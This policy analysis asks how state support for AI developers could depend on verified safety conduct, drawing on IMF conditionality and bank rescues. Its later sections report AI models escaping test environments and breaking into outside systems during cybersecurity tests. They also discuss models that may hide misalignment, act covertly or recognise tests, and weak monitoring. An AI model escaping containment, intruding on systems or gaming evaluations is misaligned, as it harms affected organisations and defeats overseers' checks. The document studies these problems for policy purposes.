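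Colombia once qualified for IMF help without further conditions, but is now negotiating over them in a crisis. A likely condition of new help is a planned "Rescue Law" that would cut spending by 2.2% of GDP, or about $14 billion (Bocanegra, *Colombia faces hurdles to meet IMF commitments under possible lending deal*, 2026). The president has only a fragile majority in Congress. An IMF team arrived in early November to discuss a loan of $4–5 billion, but the two sides had not agreed on a deal (The Rio Times, *Colombia Weighs Up to US$5 Billion IMF Loan*, 2026).

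Years of overspending explain both Colombia's loss of the credit line and the later crisis, so the suspension is not to blame for all of this. The fall in bond prices probably made matters somewhat worse. The case also gives reason to doubt that early conditions work well, because Colombia had had the credit line for 16 years and knew that it could lose it, yet let its deficit grow.

### Do important countries get easier terms?

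The IMF suspended Colombia's credit line even though Colombia is a fairly close American ally. Research on ordinary loans suggests that powerful allies often help a country, though they affect the terms and penalties more than the amount lent.

Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. IMF payments usually stop automatically when a country misses a target, without discussion by the Board. The Board must approve the decision to resume lending and can soften the terms, so politics has more influence at that stage. Stone therefore measured how long each suspension lasted.

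| Tie to a powerful country | Estimated effect on the length of a suspension |
|---|---|
| Most American aid rather than least | Under 6 months rather than almost 24 |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone, which France backs | About 17 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About a year shorter |

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The effect of Commonwealth membership, for example, could be anywhere from two weeks to two years. French aid made no clear difference, and neither did the size of a country's IMF quota, so leniency towards bigger economies does not fully explain the pattern. A fall in central bank reserves helped to predict when the IMF would suspend a programme but not how long the suspension would last.

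Stone explains this as time inconsistency. The IMF's main shareholders want borrowers to believe it will enforce its conditions, but in any given case they may be reluctant to weaken a useful ally. Countries with powerful allies foresee this and break their conditions more often. The IMF therefore suspends their programmes more often, but for less time.

Stone found no evidence that an IMF programme in good standing made coups less likely, which does not support defending leniency as a way to prevent political collapse in fragile countries. Such a programme did seem to keep cabinet governments in office longer, by more than a year on the best estimate, which gives a friendly power another reason to intervene.

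Evidence like this is hard to interpret because countries with close ties to America or France may differ from others in ways that also affect their programmes. Temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council offer a cleaner comparison. Ten of its 15 seats rotate, and each country holds one for two years. Winning a seat makes a country's vote more valuable to the United States without changing its economy much.

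Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2006), in *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?*, found that temporary members of the Security Council were more likely to have an IMF programme and faced fewer conditions, but did not get larger loans. In a later study of up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries, they estimated that members received about 30% fewer conditions.

In *Independent Actor or Agent?*, Dreher and Jensen (2007) found a similar pattern in 206 letters of intent, in which governments set out the policies they promise to follow. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly had fewer conditions, especially before elections, while countries that were not American allies had to accept more conditions at election time.

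Copelovitch (2014) notes that scholars still disagree about what drives IMF lending, and that some see the IMF as a technical institution guided mostly by economic criteria. Counting conditions is also a crude way to measure leniency, because it gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as the sale of a national airline. A shorter list may even be better, given what Reinsberg and colleagues found about programmes with many structural conditions. Stone's study avoids the problems with counting conditions because it measures penalties, but its data cover only one continent in the 1990s.

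Rules can limit favouritism to some extent. The IMF has special criteria for exceptionally large loans. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *2025 IEO Annual Report* (2025) judges them an improvement on the earlier case-by-case approach, but finds shortcomings in their design and use. The office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026) includes plans to evaluate how the IMF handles political considerations more generally.

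On balance, the evidence that strategic importance softens conditions is good, because researchers found this effect with several different measures. Stone writes that the United States saw no vital interests in Africa in the 1990s. If political ties softened conditions even there, they would probably do so at least as much for an AI developer that a government considered essential to its rivalry with China.

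### The trade-off between early and late conditions

Conditions set after trouble starts have force only while the borrower still needs help. Stone found that governments with large short-term debts kept their programmes in good standing for longer, probably because alarming other lenders would have hurt them most. Paying in instalments prolongs this pressure. Nepal News' *Nepal's Economy at a Crossroads* (2026) reports that Nepal received the last $42.9 million of its $384 million loan only after a seventh review, more than four years after the IMF approved it. Once the IMF has paid the final instalment, it has much less to withhold. The US Treasury similarly lost control over bankers' pay when their banks repaid their rescue money.

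Late conditions come after the damage has begun, and expecting them gives governments a reason to delay asking for help. One theme of the IMF's current review of its loan conditions is encouraging countries to seek help early (IMF 2026).

Conditions set before a crisis can influence a government while it is still deciding how much to borrow, but enforcing them can cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. Suppose a country's policies have slipped, and disqualifying it has a 20% chance of setting off a crisis that would cost 300, for an expected cost of 60. If keeping it in the scheme would cost only 40, by making other members less careful, the IMF will be tempted to keep it. A country that understands this has less to fear from letting its policies slip, particularly if its collapse would hurt many others.

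Smaller penalties would be easier to impose. The gradual cuts to Mexico's credit line suggest that a line can shrink without causing alarm, although Mexico qualified throughout and asked for some of the cuts. The IMF also has a halfway arrangement, the Precautionary and Liquidity Line, for countries that are basically sound but have some weaknesses. Countries must qualify in advance, and the IMF can still set targets afterwards. Most of the economists and officials whom Bocanegra consulted thought this arrangement would suit Colombia best.

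An AI developer that lost a safety qualification could face a similar exit problem. Investors and customers might abandon it just when it needed money to fix the fault, and officials would hesitate to disqualify it if they expected this.

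## What state support do AI developers get now, and on what terms?

The IMF can set conditions in advance because some countries want its credit lines enough to meet them. The American government could also set conditions now, instead of waiting for an AI developer to get into trouble, because it already offers developers and their suppliers much that they want, including land, faster permits, tax relief, contracts, loans and help with foreign sales. So far it has attached hardly any conditions that concern the safety of AI models.

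### What the American government provides

| Support | Known amount | Main condition | Does it concern AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land | 16 Energy Department sites identified | Large, important to security or officially designated | No |
| Faster permits | No published value | Same as for land | No |
| Loans, grants and guarantees for data centres | No published total | Same as for land | No |
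| Tax relief on equipment | Roughly 2% of the price | Buying the equipment | No |
| Help with power | $1 billion loan for one reactor | Repayment and a reactor licence | No, only reactor safety |
| Defence contracts | Up to $200 million each for four developers in 2025 | Doing the agreed work | Not as a general rule |
| Civilian contracts | No published total | Language models free of ideological bias | No |
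| Export promotion | No published total | Cybersecurity measures and export controls | Partly |

The rules for land, permits and finance come mostly from the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. A data centre, or a project that supplies data centres with power or equipment, qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. None of these conditions concerns the models that developers will train there, so how careful a developer is doesn't affect whether a project qualifies.

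Trump also directed the Commerce Department to offer these projects financial support, such as loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, the order presumes that the government has no substantial control over it, which helps the project avoid a full environmental review. The presumption applies only to environmental law, but it is consistent with a policy of giving support with few conditions.

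The tax relief may be worth more than any of the cash. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it. On $10 billion of servers, the deduction saves $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate. Getting that saving at once, rather than in five equal yearly parts, is worth about $190 million at 5% annual interest. Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to a Senate committee in June 2026, put the amount that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest in 2026 at about $700 billion. If half of that qualified, the relief would be worth nearly $7 billion on the same assumptions. Officials don't decide whether each company deserves the relief, so they could not withdraw it from a careless developer without a change in the law.

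State help with power often reaches AI developers indirectly. The US government is backing a $1 billion loan to the electricity company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. Because Constellation is the borrower, it would be awkward to make the loan depend on how Microsoft tests its models.

Government contracts pay developers for work, so their value as support is much smaller than their price. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are free of ideological bias. Another order created a programme to promote exports of American AI. Applicants must offer a full package of chips, models and applications, including measures to keep the models secure. Of the current terms, this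 security requirement is the closest to a safety condition, but it mainly protects models from theft and hacking rather than preventing the models from harming the public.

Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that is highly critical of the industry. Her list also includes up to $1 billion of AI funding in the 2025 law and partnerships that open national laboratories to companies. She says a bailout has arguably already begun and wants Congress to commit to stopping it. But the institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing, and most of this support goes to companies that are not close to collapse, so "subsidy" would be more accurate. Her concern is still reasonable, because a government that has helped an industry expand may find it harder to let that industry shrink.

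The $1 billion loan and the $1 billion of funding together equal about 0.3% of what those four companies plan to invest this year, so threatening to withhold them would have little effect. Speed may matter more. Myers West cites a finding that 40% of the data centres planned for 2026 are behind schedule. At an 8% cost of capital, leaving a finished $10 billion data centre idle for a year would cost $800 million, not counting lost sales. That is about four times the tax relief on $10 billion of servers. Faster permits could be a strong incentive, but only for projects that are waiting for permits rather than for equipment or workers.

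Other governments supply computing power more directly. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol for researchers, and promised in January 2025 to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Chinese cities have given companies vouchers to help them rent computing power, and some Chinese provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. That condition is firm, but its purpose is to help the country's chipmakers. A government that owns the machines can easily choose who uses them, but this gives it little influence over a company such as Google, which has far more computing power of its own.

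### The January 2025 order on federal sites

The American government briefly tied support to safety. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for data centres capable of training the most advanced models. Companies would compete to lease the sites, and the departments would announce the winners by 30 June 2025. The target was to start building by January 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027.

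A company that leased a site would have had to follow government standards for physical security, cybersecurity and supply chains. These standards covered model weights, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The company would also have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models, to work together on evaluating any model it developed, ran or stored at the site. According to the American Public Power Association, the evaluations would have covered risks to safety and security, and ways the models could serve national security.

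In return, the company got a site and quick permits. It got no subsidy, because it had to pay the market price for the land and the full cost of construction. It also had to arrange enough new clean power to run the data centre.

These conditions were ex ante but fairly weak. A developer had to cooperate with an evaluation but did not have to pass it, and the order set no level of danger at which a developer had to stop training or lose its lease. The security terms were stronger because the Defense Department was to write rules for protecting the computing hardware, with penalties for breaking them. All the terms applied only to work at the leased site, so a developer could have kept its most worrying model in a data centre on private land.

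Trump's order of July 2025 revoked Biden's. The conditions had lasted just over six months and ended before construction was due to start on any of the data centres. Federal land remained available, but subject to the four tests of size, security and designation.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticised the old order for burdening data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). This suggests that the conditions on laboratory security and model evaluations were not the main target. The new president revoked the whole order, which also contained rules on clean power and labour standards that he opposed. The conditions were never very credible, because a company planning a data centre for the end of 2027 could see that a new president might cancel them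 within weeks.

### Promises in the White House Accord

The administration's main response to AI safety has been to ask for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears in its place in later lists of the signatories.) Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the accord asks for:

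1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
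4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

This structure is sensible because people with a different job may catch a problem that an engineer overlooks or hides. But the accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

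The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

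The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before any standards are agreed, and the board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, a company could also set easy ones and pass. AI Frontiers objected that the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose who checks them, and the same objection applies here.

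### What a developer would lose by breaking the accord

The accord and its deadlines don't make land, loans, contracts or permits depend on compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company doesn't have to sign it to get support. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft, which will get power from the reactor at Three Mile Island, is among the six signatories.

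The government also has a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Under a June 2026 order, developers can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch.

The government has more power in practice than these documents suggest. That same month, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. So an AI company that breaks the accord has some reason to expect trouble from the government.

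Officials have encouraged this expectation. In October the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Trump threatened unspecified penalties for companies whose AI agents broke into government systems.

This resembles constructive ambiguity, except that developers are unsure about a punishment instead of a rescue. It might work to some extent. If skipping an audit saved a developer $500 million and being punished would cost it $5 billion, a chance of punishment above 10% would deter it. But nobody has said which failures would be punished, so developers have as much reason to avoid annoying officials as to avoid danger. They may also hesitate to report incidents if a report could lead to punishment, just as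 banks hesitate to ask for emergency loans.

The terms may soon become firmer. The White House's AI task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including how to control models and hold developers accountable. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work, which would end in mid-February 2027.

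### A government share in AI companies

The support described so far doesn't give the government a stake in the companies it helps. But in August 2025, the government took about 10% of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. This raised the question of whether it would also take stakes in AI developers.

OpenAI seems to have raised the idea itself. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters story from July, cites a Financial Times report that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A 5% stake would be worth about $70 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September.

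Trump has not decided whether the US government should take shares in the leading AI companies. When TIME asked why it had not done so, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that he ruled out nationalising them in the same interview, published on 1 October. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

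In the rescues of 2008–2009, governments took shares in firms in exchange for saving them. OpenAI would be giving the government shares while it could still raise money privately. Reuters suggests that the gift could improve the company's relations with an administration that was regulating AI more actively. It would also address the complaint that the public gets nothing from the industry's enormous valuations. If the gift made a future rescue more likely, it would work somewhat like an insurance premium, though the government would have promised nothing in return.

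Owners can vote, ask questions and replace managers, which is the argument for a government stake as a safety measure. A 5% owner can't do much of this alone, and the US government did not get a seat on Intel's board with its 10%. A government can also have influence without owning shares. The US government pushed out GM's chief executive while it was still only a lender, and it got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 without owning any of the company.

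But a government that owns shares in a developer might hesitate to take actions that lower their value. Suppose the government owns 5% of a developer and is considering whether to delay its next model. The delay would prevent $3 billion of damage on average and shift $100 billion of the developer's value to a rival. The government would order the delay if it owned no shares, but with its 5% stake it would lose $5 billion, more than the damage it would prevent.

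OpenAI's proposal that every leading company hand over a similar share would solve part of this problem by making the government neutral between developers. If the government also owned 5% of the rival, it would gain there what it lost on the first developer. But it would still lose $5 billion if a safety rule slowed all the developers and cut their combined value by $100 billion, which would give it a reason to regulate the industry less strictly.

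This effect can be exaggerated, because the government already has a larger interest in the companies' success through its 21% tax on their taxable profits. But few politicians boast about corporate tax receipts, whereas Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. If the share price fell, opponents could blame the visible loss on whoever had imposed the safety rule.

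The government was lenient with AIG when it was the company's main owner, which suggests that a government stake in an AI developer is more likely to protect the company than to give the government control over it. A small stake in a healthy developer would create a weaker conflict of interest than the one at AIG, but it would give lenders a new reason to expect a rescue.

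## How could state support be tied to verified safety conduct?

A government could keep offering developers permits, contracts and legal protection instead of taking shares in them, but only if someone has checked their safety practices. The main proposals for this have quite different requirements.

| Proposal | What the state gives | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Compute Zones | Fast permits and finance for power | Protect its models from theft | Government agencies |
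| Private certification | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Meet published safety and security standards | Licensed private bodies |
| Public benefit conditions | Existing subsidies, tax relief, loans and permits | Meet rules on energy, jobs, pay and local approval | A federal agency, using independent records |

### Fast permits in return for security

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed Special Compute Zones in early 2025. In these areas the federal government would help companies build clusters of AI computers that use at least 5 gigawatts of electricity, about 50 times as much as the largest then in use. It would speed up environmental permits, lend money for new power stations and use its defence powers to prioritise orders for turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their models from the most skilled hackers working for foreign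 governments.

IFP thinks companies will not buy this much protection on their own. The theft of a powerful model could harm the whole country, while the developer would bear only part of the loss. A developer that slowed down to improve its security would also fall behind its rivals.

Developers need speed more than cheap power. By IFP's figures, the electricity for one AI chip costs about $550 a year, while the chip and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year.

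The security terms would start from existing standards, such as the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors. IFP admits that these standards would not stop the best attackers, so it also wants a government red team to try to break in. Fist's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan, calls for help from eight federal agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. Terms like these have precedents. In 2009, for example, every company that received a federal grant for modernising the electricity grid had to adopt a cybersecurity plan.

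The plan covers theft but not how models behave, so a developer could meet every term and still release a model that helps a customer make a weapon. Trump's July 2025 order also gave developers much of the support that IFP had suggested, without the security terms. A government that wanted those terms now would have to withdraw some of that support or offer something new.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

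Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes legal protection as the incentive. (Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, is not the economist who studied Lehman Brothers.) A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would audit it once a year. If the developer passed, nobody could sue it for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

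Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks courts would struggle even more to decide which uses of an intelligent machine its developer should have foreseen. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of their models, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers.

The comparison is weaker for catastrophes. A telephone company can do little to stop a fraudster's call, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon. Ball partly allows for this by suggesting that lawmakers could limit full protection to incidents below, say, $500 million in damage. Above that, a certified developer might get no protection, or courts might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise.

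Without such a limit, the plan would itself create moral hazard. Preventing misuse would do little to reduce a certified developer's liability, so the certifier's standards would have to ensure that the developer took care. The cap on nuclear liability similarly relies on reactor licensing to ensure that operators take care.

Developers will seek certification only if they fear lawsuits enough. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $100 million a year on average, and certification would cost $150 million, it will stay out. A strict liability law like the one the Future of Life Institute proposes would make protection from lawsuits more valuable. Congress could combine the two approaches by making developers fully liable and then offering some relief to those that pass an audit.

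Under Ball's safeguard against lax certifiers, the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored serious failings, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lenient certifier, because it could lose its own protection after another client's disaster. This might work well in a large industry, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If most of them chose the same certifier, the commission would hesitate to strip protection from so much of the industry. Developers would then have a reason to crowd together, like the banks in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model.

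The certificate would cover a whole company instead of a single model. Ball prefers this because developers now update models almost every week, and legal definitions of a frontier model soon go out of date. A company-wide certificate would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. But with only yearly audits, the certificate could become outdated, as Silicon Valley Bank's rating did.

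### Taking support back

The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes the toughest enforcement, although none of its conditions concerns model safety. The institute would first cut data centre subsidies. Companies that still received federal support would have to pay the full cost of their power, use renewable energy and hire permanent staff locally. None of their executives could earn more than $5 million until strong regulations were in place.

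Officials would check promises about jobs against unemployment insurance records and promises about power costs against audited bills, and would not accept a company's own statement as evidence that it had complied. A company that broke a term would automatically repay support in proportion to the breach. Repeat offenders would repay with interest and lose access to future support.

The same enforcement could work for safety terms, but bundling them with so many other demands would be risky. Each demand makes support less attractive, and some developers would refuse it, just as banks left TARP early to escape its pay limits. Unrelated demands also give a later government more reasons to cancel the whole scheme, as happened when Biden's terms on model evaluations disappeared along with rules on clean power.

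AI Now cites the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, as a working example of clawback. A company that takes the money must not do certain joint research with "foreign entities of concern" or license certain technology to them. If it breaks these terms, the Commerce Department can recover up to the full amount of its support. According to IFP, applicants also had to certify that they would not expand some kinds of advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the department can demand regular reports on security and take money back.

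These terms are fairly easy to enforce because a breach leaves evidence, such as a contract or a new factory. Vaguer terms were less effective. AI Now reports that many of the law's conditions had no legal force and that officials weakened them in practice. For example, the Commerce Department preferred applicants that promised not to buy back their own shares, but did not require the promise. One of the first awards, worth $35 million, went to the defence company BAE Systems while it was buying back billions of dollars of its own shares.

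Even a firm clawback can be negotiated away, because a later administration can trade the government's right to repayment for something it wants more. When the government took its stake in Intel in 2025, Intel announced that the deal would remove the clawback and profit-sharing terms from $2.2 billion of grants it had already received.

Clawback also suits grants better than fast permits, because a government can recover money but not the time a developer has saved. It could instead ask for a deposit when it issues the permit, and keep the money if the developer breaks the terms. Contracts and access to public supercomputers are simpler, because the government can include the terms in the agreement and end it if the developer breaks them.

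### When does it pay a developer to comply?

Suppose that complying with the terms costs a developer *k* and that the support is worth *S*. Inspectors detect a breach with probability *q*, and the government then withdraws the support with probability *c*. A developer that complies gains *S* − *k*. One that takes the support and breaks the terms gains *S*(1 − *qc*) on average. Complying is therefore the better choice when

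*q* × *c* × *S* > *k*.

Suppose compliance costs *k* = 12, the support is worth *S* = 30, and inspectors catch violations with probability *q* = 0.8. The developer will comply only if it believes that *c*, its chance of losing the support when caught, is greater than 12 ÷ (0.8 × 30) = 0.5, even though the support is worth two and a half times what compliance costs.

The value of *c* is mostly a matter of politics, but good design can lower the value that is needed. Suppose that a clawback lets the government recover last year's support of 30 as well as withdrawing this year's. The developer now stands to lose 60, and the threshold falls to 0.25. (A government may be less willing to impose the larger penalty, in which case *c* falls too.)

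Applying the terms to every leading developer also helps. Suppose 8 of the 12 is business that a careful developer would lose to less careful rivals. If those rivals must comply too, *k* falls to 4 and the threshold to about 0.17.

*S* includes only what the developer cannot get elsewhere. If the developer could build on private land instead, with a delay that cost it 10, losing a federal site would cost it only 10. It would not spend 12 to avoid that loss, even if detection and punishment were certain.

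Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and fail a developer that has complied. If they do this with probability *f*, the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*) × *c* × *S* > *k*.

With *f* = 0.2, *c* must exceed 0.67. If inspectors catch only half the breaches and wrongly fail three in ten compliant developers, *q* − *f* is 0.2. Even certain punishment would then be too weak, because 0.2 × 30 is only 6. The government therefore needs to choose terms that inspectors can check reliably.

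### What can an inspector check?

Security controls are the easiest to verify. An inspector can see whether a developer limits who can copy a model's weights, records every access and screens its staff. A red team can then try to steal the weights. A successful theft is strong evidence that the controls are inadequate, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that they work, because a foreign intelligence service may have more skill and patience than the red team.

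Incident reports are harder to check, partly because a developer may not know what its own models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

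The fourth incident dated from January, so a reporting deadline that started on discovery would have let it go unreported for more than six months. A useful condition would cover how thoroughly a developer searches for incidents as well as how quickly it reports them. The episode is also modest evidence for outside checks, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing for one. But if a developer loses more by reporting an incident than by missing it, the condition will discourage developers from looking.

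An inspector can easily confirm that a developer ran a required test before releasing a model, but it is much harder to tell whether the test would have revealed a problem. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests that developers use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

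Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, describes an eleven-month gap in an automated filter relevant to chemical and biological risks. An inspector who asked only whether Anthropic had a filter would have passed the company.

Test results can also be disputed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If state support had depended on that threshold, Anthropic could have kept or lost it depending on how the disagreement was resolved.

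### METR's review of misalignment risk

The hardest condition to verify is a low risk of misaligned behaviour. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and a capable model might hide this during tests. Anthropic's 186-page report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic's argument rests on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped its notice.

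In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

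The review was fairly light because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's verdict shows how much would depend on the wording of a condition. Anthropic would have passed if it had needed only to show that the risk was probably low, but not if it had needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Other leading developers would probably have failed that stricter test too. A favourable verdict that rests on limited capabilities also goes out of date as soon as the developer trains a more capable model, so it would be a poor basis for support that lasts ten years, such as a long lease on federal land.

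Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing too soon. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Outside investigators should therefore focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

A government could support only developers that let investigators examine their models and records, question their staff and publish what they find. Investigators can tell fairly reliably whether a developer has given them this access, though the access does not guarantee that its models are safe.

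Independent evaluators' access has already improved at one company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Publishing the evidence is proving more difficult. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A government inspector could read such evidence in confidence, as bank examiners do, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

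### State laws that conditions could build on

Some of the necessary checks already exist or will soon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

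New York's fine is a weak incentive by itself. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not persuade a developer to take a precaution that cost $2 million. State support can be worth hundreds of times as much as the fine, and a government could use the documents these laws require to decide who gets it. For instance, a developer might qualify only if it had published its framework, reported its incidents on time and corrected any serious failing that its Illinois auditor found. Protecting whistleblowers would help raise *q*, because employees can see breaches that inspectors miss.

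States could also set conditions without waiting for the federal government. Many give data centres tax relief, and they could limit it to developers that pass an audit.

Congress might remove this foundation by overriding state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei defends the company's record in a reply to another critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, by pointing out that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. Until the Illinois audits begin, the nearest substitute is the outside auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord.

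### Who chooses the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too little independence and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

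METR's conduct has been better than this suggests. METR (2026) found in May 2026 that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR's later reviews were also critical, and an auditor unwilling to challenge Anthropic would be unlikely to publish them. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot take anything away from it. If state support depended on the auditor's findings, a developer could lose that support after an unfavourable finding. A favourable finding would also become far more valuable to the developer, so the auditor would need more protection from pressure.

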